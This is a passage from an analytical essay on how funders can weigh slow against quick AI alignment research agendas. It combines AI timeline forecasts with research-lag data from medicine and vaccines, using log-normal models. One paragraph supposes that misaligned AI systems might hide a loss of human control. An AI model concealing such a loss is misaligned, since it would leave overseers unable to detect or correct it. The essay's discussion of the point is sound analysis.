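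Under this rule, a funder of a slow agenda may do better to back several unusual approaches that might finish early, even if most would take longer than the standard one. In a quick agenda, the priority is to keep projects from stalling, and a dull but dependable method may be the better choice.

Greater uncertainty about the deadline also moves the arrival chance towards one half. If σT rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the wide agenda's chance rises from 17% to 23% and the narrow agenda's from 10% to 19%. The narrow agenda gains more because its own lags have less spread. The difference in spread between the two agendas therefore matters less when a funder knows less about the deadline.

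### Where the rule depends on the log-normal assumption

The turning point is exactly one half because the two bell curves are symmetric, and it moves with other distributions. If the deadline has a constant hazard rate and a median of 8 years, a project that takes exactly 8 years has a 50% chance of being in time. Giving the lag a σ of 0.85 around the same median lowers this to 48%. The shift is small, and the rule still works well for agendas that are clearly slow or quick.

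The shape of the fast tail matters more. A log-normal distribution always leaves some chance of a very short lag, but real research may have a minimum lag. An agenda might produce nothing usable until a new generation of researchers has been trained, or until one experiment has run for years. Suppose that every project in the wide agenda that would have finished in under 10 years instead takes exactly 10. With the log-normal deadline, the chance of arriving in time falls from 17% to 14%. With a deadline fixed at year 8, it falls from 10% to zero.

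Some other distributions have a much thicker fast tail. If the lag and the deadline both have constant hazard rates, the arrival chance has a simple formula, which appears as a special case in *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026). In terms of medians:

P = median T / (median T + median L)

For medians of 8 and 24 years, this gives 25%, well above the wide agenda's 17%. But it also implies that about 3% of the projects finish within their first year, compared with about one in 10,000 in the wide log-normal agenda. The smaller figure is more plausible for foundational research, so 25% is probably too high. The two distributions have the same median, so a funder could choose between them only by examining the fastest projects, which are the rarest and therefore the hardest to study.

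Another weakness of the log-normal distribution is that it gives very late deadlines so little probability. With a median of 8 years and a σ of 0.8, the chance that the deadline is more than a century away is less than 0.1%. Ord, whose median is later, gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of taking more than 100 years. If a funder assigns a 10% chance to the deadline never coming and keeps the log-normal distribution for the other 90%, the wide agenda's chance of arriving in time rises to 26% and the narrow agenda's to 19%.

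A residual value of 0.1 would have changed the value of the two agendas by the same amount, because in each case the funder would recover a tenth of the value otherwise lost.

The rule compares agendas with the same median lag, but widening a log-normal distribution around a fixed median raises its average. The wide agenda's average lag is about 34 years, and the narrow agenda's is 25. If a funder compares agendas with the same average instead, a wide spread looks better. A wide agenda with an average lag of 25 years would have a median of about 17 years and a 25% chance of arriving in time, compared with 10% for the narrow one.

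For quick agendas, nearly all of the harm from a larger σL disappears if the average lag is held fixed. When σL rises from 0.3 to 0.85 and the average lag stays at 3.1 years, the median lag falls to 2.2 years and the chance of arriving in time stays at about 87%. A funder who reads that a field's research "typically" takes a certain number of years therefore needs to know whether that figure is a median or an average before using it in the formula.

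## Turning AI forecasts into a deadline distribution

The calculations so far assumed a deadline with a median of 8 years and a σ of 0.8. A funder has to get such numbers from published forecasts. The median dates in these forecasts for AI that can do roughly everything a human professional can do at a desk range from about one year to more than twenty years away.

### The newest forecasts

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the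 useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, expect AI sooner. In *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), they predict when someone will first build, test and publicly announce such a system. On average, they gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033 as of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market on the same question, had an expected year of 2036, which is a mean rather than a median.

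The shortest of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo leads. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo's four-year median, which Ord discussed, was for this broader milestone and is now out of date.

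| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI on sale, and most of the panel agrees | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters (same survey) | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Public forecasters (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | General AI publicly announced | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
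| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

### Why the dates differ by decades

Some of the gap between the forecasts comes from their different milestones. An AI system could take over research inside one company well before anyone sells an affordable system that can do every office job. The Metaculus question also has unusual criteria, including a two-hour test in which judges try to tell the system from a human. *Forecasting AGI*, an essay from early 2025, suggests that differences in wording may explain why Manifold and Metaculus gave different dates at the time.

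But wording cannot explain most of the gap between the expert panel and the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues expect much faster progress. They think AI that beats top experts at virtually everything has roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028, even though such AI would be at least as capable as the panel's AGI.

Their reason is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The biggest influence on their new forecast was a November report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.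 The panel and the Metaculus forecasters gave their dates months before METR published the report.

The groups also have different track records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it the most and AI experts somewhat less, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. For example, the median expert in the institute's own survey predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. This underestimation is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, although 18 months of forecasts are a weak test of anyone's judgement about 2050.

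Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the short forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's internal data show its AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply, and from June to October 2026 the length of those tasks grew more slowly than the trends predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. His findings and METR's could both be true, since AI might greatly speed up a company's research while still failing at many long tasks.

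### Matching the forecast to the deadline

A funder who has chosen a deadline needs a forecast of the event that most closely matches it. For tools to check automated AI researchers, that event is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. No forecast in the table exactly matches the deadline for research meant to prevent a loss of human control. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but thinks passing the point of no return that year is realistic but unlikely. A funder who used the first estimate for the point of no return would set the deadline too early.

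This error matters more when the event is closer. If loss of control comes two years after the forecast milestone, a median of 4 years becomes 6, and the wide agenda's chance of arriving in time rises from 6% to 12%. Moving the median from 24 years to 26 raises that chance only from 50% to 53%.

Some forecasts assume conditions that might not hold. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. A funder also needs to know what happens if there is a slowdown. Suppose the median deadline is 4 years away without a slowdown, but there is a one in four chance of a slowdown that moves it to 12 years. The wide agenda's chance of arriving in time is 6% in the first case and 28% in the second, so its overall chance is 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 28%, or about 12%. More than half of that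 comes from the slowdown case, which the forecast excludes.

### Fitting the curve

The headline date of 2050 is the experts' median only if AGI arrives this century. To include the other 20%, the funder multiplies each of the experts' percentages by 0.8. A 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%, and the 50% chance by 2050 becomes 40%. (Multiplying the medians of two separate questions is an approximation, because the same person need not be at the median for both.)

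On a log-normal curve, the logarithm of each date is ln(median) + σz, where z comes from the standard bell curve. For chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, z is −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84. Plotting the logarithm of the years remaining against z should therefore give a straight line with slope σ. The experts' four points are very close to a line, with a median of 31 years and a σ of 1.03:

| Date | Years from 2026 | Experts' chance that AGI has arrived | Fitted curve |
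|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 13 | 20% | 20% |
| 2050 | 24 | 40% | 40% |
| 2065 | 39 | 60% | 59% |
| 2100 | 74 | 80% | 80% |

The survival curve is 100% minus the last column. Its median is about 2057, seven years later than the headline. If the funder had ignored the 20% and fitted only the conditional quartiles, the median would have been 24 years and σ about 0.8. The σ used so far is realistic in that case.

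The Metaculus forecast has a nearer median but a longer tail. In late October 2025, the question's quartiles were October 2028, June 2033 and June 2045 (Anthony, 2020). A log-normal curve with a median of 7.6 years and a σ of 1.4 also fits these closely. The curve puts a 1.3% probability on dates after 2199, and Metaculus forecasters put 1.4% on them around August 2025, so it seems to describe even the far tail well.

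A curve fitted to a forecast needs points on both sides of the median. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Halstead considered when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A log-normal curve through those two points has a median of 2.3 years and a σ of 1.5. It also implies an 8% chance of the event within three months, which Halstead probably did not believe. Both of his points are later than the median, so they give almost no information about early dates.

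### "Not this century" and never

The experts' remaining 20% includes futures in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never arrives. A slow agenda has plenty of time in both cases. But if AI never becomes powerful enough to escape human control, an alignment method won't prevent a catastrophe, though it might still improve ordinary products.

In an earlier calculation, a 10% chance that the deadline never comes raised the wide agenda's chance of arriving in time from 17% to 26%, because every future without a deadline counted as a success. If research is worth nothing in those futures, the agenda's expected value falls to 16% of its full value. A funder should keep some probability for very late deadlines and count futures with no deadline separately. With the curve fitted to the experts' forecast, the wide agenda has a 57% chance of arriving in time. If half of the last 20% of probability means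 "never", only about 48 of those 57 percentage points have any value.

### How sensitive the answer is to the median

The next table changes only the median of the deadline and keeps its σ at 0.8. As before, the wide and narrow agendas have a median lag of 24 years. The quick agenda has a median lag of 3 years and a σ of 0.3.

| Median time to the deadline | Wide agenda | Narrow agenda | Quick agenda |
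|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6% | 2% | 63% |
| 8 years | 17% | 10% | 87% |
| 24 years | 50% | 50% | 99% |

All three medians are close to ones that forecasters have held recently. Before November, Kokotajlo's median was four years. The Metaculus median is near eight, and the experts' conditional median is 24. Someone who moves from a median of 24 years to one of four should cut their estimate of the wide agenda's value by almost nine tenths, and of the quick agenda's value by just over a third.

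A funder who trusts none of the forecasts completely can combine them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, asked its staff how much they trusted each of several earlier forecasts and used their answers as weights to average the probabilities. It warned that the forecasts covered slightly different events. Averaging the probabilities from the three medians above with equal weights gives the wide agenda about a 25% chance of arriving in time. Using only the middle median would give 17%, and averaging the medians themselves to get 12 years would give 28%. Two thirds of the 25% comes from the 24-year forecast, which has only a third of the weight.

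The tail matters even more for the AI Futures Project's newest forecast. It gives an even chance of AI that beats top experts by the start of 2028, so the median is about 1.1 years. The wide agenda then has a 0.5% chance of being in time if σ is 0.8, and a 3% chance if σ is 1.4, as in the Metaculus forecast. For a slow agenda, what these forecasters expect if 2028 passes without such a system matters more than whether they put the chance before then at 35% or 65%.

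### Most of a slow agenda's value lies in late deadlines

With a median deadline of 8 years and a σ of 0.8, the wide agenda's 17% divides up as follows:

| Deadline | Probability | Chance of being in time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 8 years | 50% | 3% | 1.7 points |
| 8 to 12 years | 20% | 15% | 3.0 points |
| 12 to 22 years | 20% | 32% | 6.4 points |
| After 22 years | 10% | 63% | 6.3 points |

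The latest 30% of deadlines account for about 73% of the chance that the research arrives in time, and the latest 10% alone account for over a third. For the quick agenda, the latest 30% account for only about 34%, because its projects usually arrive in time even when the deadline is earlier.

A funder of slow research is therefore betting mainly on late deadlines, even though they believe an early one is more likely than not. The wide agenda's chance is 24% with the curve fitted to the Metaculus forecast, but would be 16% with the same median and a σ of only 0.8. About four fifths of the 24% comes from the latest 30% of deadlines, which are more than 16 years away. Two forecasters who publish the same median can still reasonably disagree about whether to fund such an agenda.

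Cotton-Barratt's reason for giving early scenarios extra weight is also a serious objection to counting late deadlines at full value. If the deadline is 25 years away, the people and money that arrive by then might produce the same result anyway, so today's project would only have produced it sooner.

Suppose, for example, that a success today is worth its full value if the deadline falls within 8 years, 75% if it falls in 8 to 12 years, 50% in 12 to 22, and 25% after that. The wide agenda's value then falls from 17% to about 9% of the full amount, and the quick agenda's falls from 87% to 65%. The quick agenda goes from being worth about five times as much as the wide one to over seven times as much.

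These weights are guesses, and they treat all research as equally easy for latecomers to replace. The objection is strongest against agendas that are slow only because few people work on them, and weaker against those that need a long sequence of steps.

### Updating when the deadline has not come

If a year passes without the deadline arriving, the funder removes the dates that have gone by and rescales the probabilities of the remaining dates. After s years without the deadline, the chance of going another t years without it is S(s + t)/S(s).

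| Years passed without the deadline | Median time still left, σ = 0.8 | Median time still left, σ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 7.6 years |
| 5 | 5.6 years | 10.3 years |

After five years of waiting, the median time left has grown with the longer tail, because five uneventful years are good evidence that progress is slow, but it has fallen with the shorter tail. Even with the shorter tail, it eventually starts to grow, reaching about 7 years after 20 years of waiting. Discussing its own forecasts, the AI Futures Project similarly expected to become less certain about when its milestone would arrive if it seemed to be slipping, since the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

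The same evidence changes how much to trust each forecaster. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to the expert panel and to a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. The experts' fitted curve gives almost no chance of AGI by then. If 2028 begins without it, the funder should raise the panel's weight to about two thirds and lower the other forecaster's to one third. This fairly mild change would not justify dropping the shorter forecast.

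Forecasts usually move much more than this, because people learn from events other than the absence of a deadline. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its date for fully automated coding moved about three to five years later (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. FutureSearch, which tracks prominent forecasters, found that most moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

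Agreement between methods gives little protection against such shifts. In August the group's three methods for estimating when automated coding will arrive gave similar answers, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. Yet his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report three months later. A funder planning a ten-year agenda should probably use a larger σ than any one forecaster's current percentiles imply, and refit the curve whenever a major forecast changes.

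All this assumes that people will know whether the deadline has passed. They would probably notice a superhuman AI researcher, at least inside the company that built it. Loss of control might be harder to detect, especially if misaligned systems had reason to hide it. One person Zvi quotes responded to Lifland's warning by asking what would follow if humans had already lost control three months earlier. If the deadline is loss of control, a year with no sign of it is weaker evidence that the deadline is still ahead than the formula assumes, because control could have been lost without visible signs.

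## Lags in medical research and what their medians hide

A funder who has a probability distribution over deadlines also needs one for research lags, and nobody has measured those lags for alignment research. Medical research is the usual substitute. Patents, trial registers, drug approvals and clinical guidelines carry dates, so researchers can work out how long a discovery took to reach patients. Their estimates range from about 8 years to more than 50, largely because the studies measure different intervals.

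### Three different 17-year lags

The most quoted answer is 17 years. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on medical lags, few of them comparable with one another, and found that the 17-year figure came from three sources:

- Balas and Boren (2000) added together the results of separate studies, each covering a different stage between original research and use in practice.
- Grant and colleagues (2003) took five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the citations back through four generations of papers. Three of the advances took 17 years, artificial surfactant took 13, and intravenous feeding took 21.
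- Wratschko (2009) gave 17 years as the longest time from the discovery of a drug to its sale. His average was 12.

Only Balas and Boren followed research all the way into practice. One of the studies they added up gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues calculate that including this range would change the total to 17–23 years. They also suspect that the three figures agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories cover only a limited period. If so, the tail of long lags is longer than the published averages suggest.

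Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, point out that Balas and Boren also did their own analysis, which estimated how long after a landmark study clinical use of its findings took to reach 50% in nine areas of medicine. The average was 15.6 years, with 6.3 years for the findings to reach reviews and textbooks and another 9.3 for them to reach practice. The 17-year figure remains far better known. Of 135 papers from 2024 and early 2025 that cited Balas and Boren, 77 did so for the 17-year gap.

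More recent work found a similar lag. According to a 2025 review, *So what?*, Khan and colleagues studied five ways of preventing or detecting cancer, including mammography and HPV vaccination. The time from publication to implementation averaged 15 years and ranged from 13 to 21. These figures exclude the time spent doing the research, so a project beginning today would need longer.

### What the main studies measured

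In a 2008 study described by Science-Based Medicine, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues chose treatments supported by at least one study with over 1,000 citations. They then looked for the first publication or patent that described each treatment.

In *Timelines of translational science* (2017), McNamee, Walsh and Ledley examined 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2014. Most drugs act on a particular target, such as a protein. The number of papers about a target typically grows exponentially for a time and then levels off. McNamee and colleagues measured the lag from the start of the exponential growth, which they could date for the targets of 102 drugs.

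*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) contains seven case studies on heart disease and mental health. It usually measures the time from when a treatment or policy had been defined and chosen for testing to its national roll-out in the UK.

Two newer studies cover more treatments or more recent ones. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, traced 367 therapies from their first animal experiment. Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025), in *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, measured how long 22 cancer treatments took to enter German clinical guidelines.

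| Study | Start | End | Typical lag | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science-Based Medicine | First publication or patent | First very highly cited study | Median 24 years | Middle half 14 to 44 |
| McNamee and colleagues | Rapid growth of research on the target | US approval | Median 36 years | Not given as a range |
| McNamee and colleagues | First human trial | US approval | Median 8 years | 4 to 20 |
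| Hanney and colleagues | Treatment or policy defined and chosen for testing (for smoking, first evidence of harm) | UK roll-out | No average | 18 to 54 |
| Ineichen and colleagues | First animal study | Approval | Median 10 years | Up to 34 |
| Borchert and colleagues | First human trial | German guideline | Mean 9 years | Up to 20.8 |

### The start point can move the lag by decades

Two rows of the table describe the same drugs. Their median lag is 36 years measured from the growth of research on the target, but only 8 years measured from the first human trial. McNamee and colleagues also cite an earlier study that included many of the same drugs. It found a median of 22 years, measured from the papers that first identified the target or an early version of the drug.

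If a funder combines each of these medians with the earlier log-normal deadline (median 8 years, σ = 0.8) and gives the lags the same spread as the wide agenda, the chance of arriving in time is 50% with a median lag of 8 years, 19% with 22, and 10% with 36. All three medians can be correct, but they apply to projects at different stages. A funder should use 8 years for a drug that is ready for its first trial, and something closer to 36 for a newly discovered protein.

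Choosing a start point is hard even within one industry. The Office of Health Economics' *Literature review on time lags in areas relevant to the private sector* (2015) compares studies of drug development and finds much more agreement about end points than about start points. Lags average about 8 years when counted from the first human trial. They average 24 years when counted from the key enabling discovery, with a median of 19 and a range of 7 to 67. It is often unclear which discovery was the key one, especially for drugs that improve on older drugs.

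Lags can also be negative. Ineichen and colleagues found 49 therapies whose first animal experiment came after their first human trial. Borchert and colleagues found a few cancer treatments that guidelines recommended before the trial results were published, and one trial that did not affect a guideline until almost 12 years after publication.

The length of a lag also depends on the end point chosen. Hanney and colleagues counted from the first evidence linking smoking to illness, and found a lag of 26 years to a British ban on television advertising and 54 years to a widespread advertising ban. For alignment, the equivalent choice might be whether to stop counting when the first developer uses a method or when the last one that needs it does.

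### The fast tail is missing from the published figures

A funder cannot work out from a median lag of 24 years how many projects finished within 8. The 2008 study is unusually helpful because it also reports the range of the middle half of the lags, so the earlier calculations could fit a log-normal curve to it. About 10% of lags are under 8 years on that curve, but that figure depends on the curve's assumed shape. The true share could be 5% or 15% with the same median and middle half, and the chance of meeting a deadline fixed at year 8 would then be half or one and a half times as large.

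Morris and colleagues complain that most of the papers they reviewed ignored the distribution of lags. They suggest studying the fastest and slowest research to learn what sets each apart. A funder facing a deadline has more to gain from studying the fastest.

The 24-year median also combines two different groups. For treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or found to be smaller, the median was 44 years. For the rest it was 16.5 years, and individual lags ranged from 4 to 50. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s claimed that they greatly reduced deaths, so their long lags are weak evidence of how slowly research moves.

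A funder who wants results that hold up should probably use the 16.5-year median. With the log-normal deadline and the wide agenda's spread, this raises the estimated chance of arriving in time from 17% to 27%. The study's wider definition of discovery, which counts from the first drug of the same class, would undo much of that gain because it raises the median for treatments that held up to 22 years.

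### Most findings never reach use

All the lags in the table describe research that succeeded. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), some of the same researchers started from the other end. They identified 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic science journals, that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002:

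- 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment;
- 19 had led to a randomised trial with a favourable result;
- 5 had led to a treatment licensed for clinical use;
- 1 was in wide use for its licensed purpose.

The completion share is the fraction of research efforts that ever reach use. If it is C, and P is the arrival chance among projects that do reach use, then:

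chance of being in use before the deadline = C × P

If late results keep a residual value r, the expected value is C × (P + r(1 − P)), because a project that never finishes has no late result to use. (Unfinished work that AI researchers could take over would need a separate allowance.)

Ineichen and colleagues give both numbers for similar groups of therapies, so a funder can multiply them with fewer assumptions. The completion shares in the next table cover 281 therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old. The arrival chances use the log-normal deadline and the wide agenda's spread.

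| Stage reached | Completion share | Median lag of those that reached it | Arrival chance of those that reached it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human study | 50% | 5 years | 66% | 33% |
| Randomised trial | 40% | 7 years | 55% | 22% |
| Approval | 5% | 10 years | 42% | 2% |

After allowing for failures, approval is about a tenth as likely to come in time as a randomised trial. A funder who looked only at the lags would think it just a little less likely.

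Ineichen and colleagues could not calculate a median lag for all therapies, successful or not, because fewer than half had reached a human study. When most projects never finish, the typical project has no lag to measure. The 10-year median for approvals is also uncertain because it is based on only 14 therapies, and slower ones may still be approved and raise it.

The share of therapies that won approval differed greatly between fields. It was three of 15 for cancer, about 1% of 166 for heart and circulatory diseases, and none of 16 for mental disorders. These shares may be too high, because the therapies came from reviews about moving treatments from animals to people, and researchers may be more likely to write such reviews in fields that have had some success.

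Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found a similarly low rate for treatments of acute injuries. Of 1,257 studies in small animals, 251 (20%) led to human trials. Of 83 drugs from those 251 studies, only 3 (3.6%) became the first of their kind to win approval for the use tested in animals. The rate for everything tested in animals must be lower, because the 3.6% excludes studies that didn't lead to human trials, although Entwistle and colleagues call it the true success rate for new therapies.

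The number of drugs that succeeded also depends on what counts as success. Another 29 of the 83 drugs won approval for a different use. That doesn't help a patient with a spinal injury, but a funder of general medical research might count it as a success.

Even the 17-year figure sometimes appears with the share of research that reaches patients. *Advancing research translation in addiction and pain*, a 2025 paper, says that innovations take an average of 17 years to reach patients and that only 14% of scientific knowledge ever does. A funder who accounted for the 17-year delay but not the 14% would overestimate the value of a typical project about sevenfold.

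### Why 24 years and 5% do not belong together

The wide agenda, which has the 24-year median from the 2008 study, has a 17% chance of arriving in time. Multiplying this by the 5% from the 2003 study gives 0.9%, which is probably too low.

The 2003 study followed its findings for between 19 and 24 years, so the five licensed treatments all had lags of less than 24 years, and any slower successes were still to come. If the wide agenda's distribution applied to these findings, only about 44% of the eventual successes would have appeared by year 21. The share of findings that eventually succeed would then be 11% instead of 5%, and the chance of being in use before the deadline would be about 2%. Multiplying 17% by 5% counts slowness twice, because slow projects are missing from the 5% and also lower the 17%.

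Even the 2% depends on the two samples being alike, and they measure different lags. One measures the time from the first description of a substance to a famous study, while the other starts at a promising result in a leading journal, which may come years after the first description, and ends at a licence. Speed and success are also related, since the contradicted treatments had long lags, so the successes in one sample may be faster or slower than those in the other.

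A better method would be to take all the findings from one period and count how many were in use after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. Those counts would account for the failures, so a funder could combine them with the deadline distribution without needing a separate median and completion share.

### After ten years without a human test

The 2003 study gives some idea of what such counts might look like. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later. This seems to conflict with the 2008 study, in which a quarter of the lags exceeded 44 years.

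Long lags can be common among the findings that get used even if a finding that has gone unused for decades will probably never be used. Suppose that 5 of 100 findings reach use within 20 years, 5 more reach it after 40 years, and the other 90 never do. A finding that is still unused after 20 years has only about a 5% chance of ever being used, but a researcher who studies only the successes will find that half of them took 40 years.

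The late revivals are worth a great deal if future value is discounted at a low rate, but almost nothing if the deadline is likely to come within 20 years. In that case, a decade without any practical test is a good reason to reconsider a project, unless its original plan included a longer period of theory.

The strongest predictor of human testing was industry involvement. When an author of the original article worked in industry, progress towards human testing was about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) reports a tenfold effect and adds that industry funding was associated with a threefold increase. Companies may have joined the projects that were already closest to use, so adding an industry author to a distant project might achieve much less. The association is still useful for forecasting because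 a funder can see at the start whether an author works in industry.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The best-known example of a very short medical lag is the first COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese researchers released the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020. According to the health magazine POZ (2020), Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech had vaccine candidates within days. Pfizer and BioNTech then tested their vaccine on more than 43,000 volunteers. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on 11 December, about 11 months after the release of the sequence (FDA, 2020). Early in the pandemic, Anthony Fauci of the US National Institutes of Health had predicted that a vaccine could take 12 to 18 months, which POZ calls optimistic.

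The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. *mRNA vaccines for infectious diseases* (Chaudhary, Weissman and Whitehead, 2021) says that the idea of mRNA vaccines met with scepticism for decades before the pandemic. *mRNA vaccines in disease prevention and treatment* explains that investors worried that the molecule was unstable, hard to deliver into the body, and likely to provoke an unwanted immune reaction. *In Vitro Transcribed RNA-Based Platform Vaccines* dates the first test of an mRNA flu vaccine in mice to 1993, and *Breaking the mold with RNA* notes that Pfizer and BioNTech were already working together on flu vaccines in 2018.

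| Start point | Time to authorisation in December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Discovery of mRNA, 1961 | 59 years |
| Laboratory-made mRNA produces protein in living mice, 1990 | 30 years |
| First mRNA flu vaccine tested in mice, 1993 | 27 years |
| Pfizer and BioNTech begin joint work on flu vaccines, 2018 | 2 years |
| Release of the virus's genetic sequence, January 2020 | 11 months |

Developing the general method for mRNA vaccines took 30 years, and producing a specific vaccine once the method was nearly ready took 11 months. A funder in 1990 who wanted an mRNA vaccine by 2000 would have been disappointed. Looking only at the 30-year history, a funder in January 2020 would have thought a vaccine for that pandemic impossible.

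The long earlier programme also made the short lag possible. Its value in 2020 depended on the method being mature before anyone knew which virus it would be used against. Some alignment research may work the same way, if general knowledge of how models behave lets researchers fix a new fault quickly. But people chose mRNA as an example after it succeeded, so it shows that very short lags happen but not how often decades of preparation lead to one.

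### Which delays would alignment share?

Some of the time in medical research protects patients. For biological drugs, the Office of Health Economics cites averages of 19.5, 29.3 and 32.9 months for the three phases of human trials and 16 months for the regulator's decision, about 8 years in total. Hanney and colleagues argue that much of this time is necessary. Screening men for a swollen abdominal artery, for example, leads some to have dangerous surgery for a swelling that would never have burst. Only a large, long trial could show whether screening did more good than harm.

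Alignment researchers can often test a method on a copy of a model, without waiting for a disease to progress or putting a patient at risk. They can repeat a failed test the same week. Unless governments introduce an approval system like medicine's, there is no reason to add eight years for trials when estimating an alignment lag.

Proven medical treatments also spread slowly. Borchert and colleagues found that cancer treatments entered a German guideline an average of 1.7 years after a large, late-stage trial was published, or three years if the recommendation relied on earlier-stage trials. Talking therapies for depression and schizophrenia spread slowly in Britain partly because the country had too few trained therapists. Alignment researchers need to convince a handful of AI developers instead of thousands of doctors, so the 9.3-year lag that Balas and Boren found between textbooks and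 practice is a poor guide. A developer may still refuse a method that is expensive or does not fit how it trains its models.

The scientific groundwork is the part of the medical lag that alignment research is most likely to share. In the study by McNamee and colleagues, about 28 of the 36 years passed before the first human trial. None of the drugs won approval before research on its target had begun to level off, which took a median of 25 years. Drugs that entered trials before this point spent an average of 11.5 years in them, compared with 8.5 years for those that entered later. McNamee and colleagues suggest that once research levels off, scientists may understand the biology well enough to design better drugs and trials. However, the study did not include failed drugs, so it cannot show that drugs fail because the research behind them is immature.

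Leaving out the trials therefore reduces the median lag from 36 years to 28, which, with the spread of the wide agenda and the log-normal deadline, raises the chance of arriving in time only from 10% to about 14%. If an alignment agenda still needs its basic concepts, most of the time it could save is in the early research. An agenda that already has a working method is more like a drug at its first trial, and would gain far more from skipping the trials.

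Emergencies show how much testing time can be cut. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the companies applied (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). *First COVID-19 Vaccine Heads to US Patients* (BioPharm International, 2020) reports that the decision was based on two months of trial data. During the AIDS epidemic, the FDA let companies apply for approval of almost all AIDS drugs without completing large trials, and these drugs had the shortest development times of any group in the study that Hanney and colleagues cite.

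Faster testing has a drawback, because trials also remove treatments that do not work. Of the therapies Ineichen and colleagues studied, 40% reached a randomised trial but only 5% won approval. The researchers think weak animal studies and small early trials are a likelier explanation than overly strict regulators. Before effective HIV drugs existed, 25 randomised trials had reported treatments that significantly improved survival. Ioannidis considers several of those results not credible in hindsight.

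An alignment method that reaches developers without comparable testing would have a shorter lag, but developers would have less reason to believe that it works. A funder who removes the trials from a medical lag must also change the completion share. The 40% that reached a randomised trial is too high, since it includes many treatments that failed there, and the 5% may be too low for a field with no regulator. The right figure is the share of methods that would prevent the harm they were designed for, which medical studies cannot provide.

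## Lags in defence research, in peacetime and in war

Defence researchers have sometimes worked against a real deadline, which medical researchers seldom do. Their peacetime lags are unusually well documented, because the US Department of Defense spent several years in the 1960s tracing where the technology in its weapons came from.

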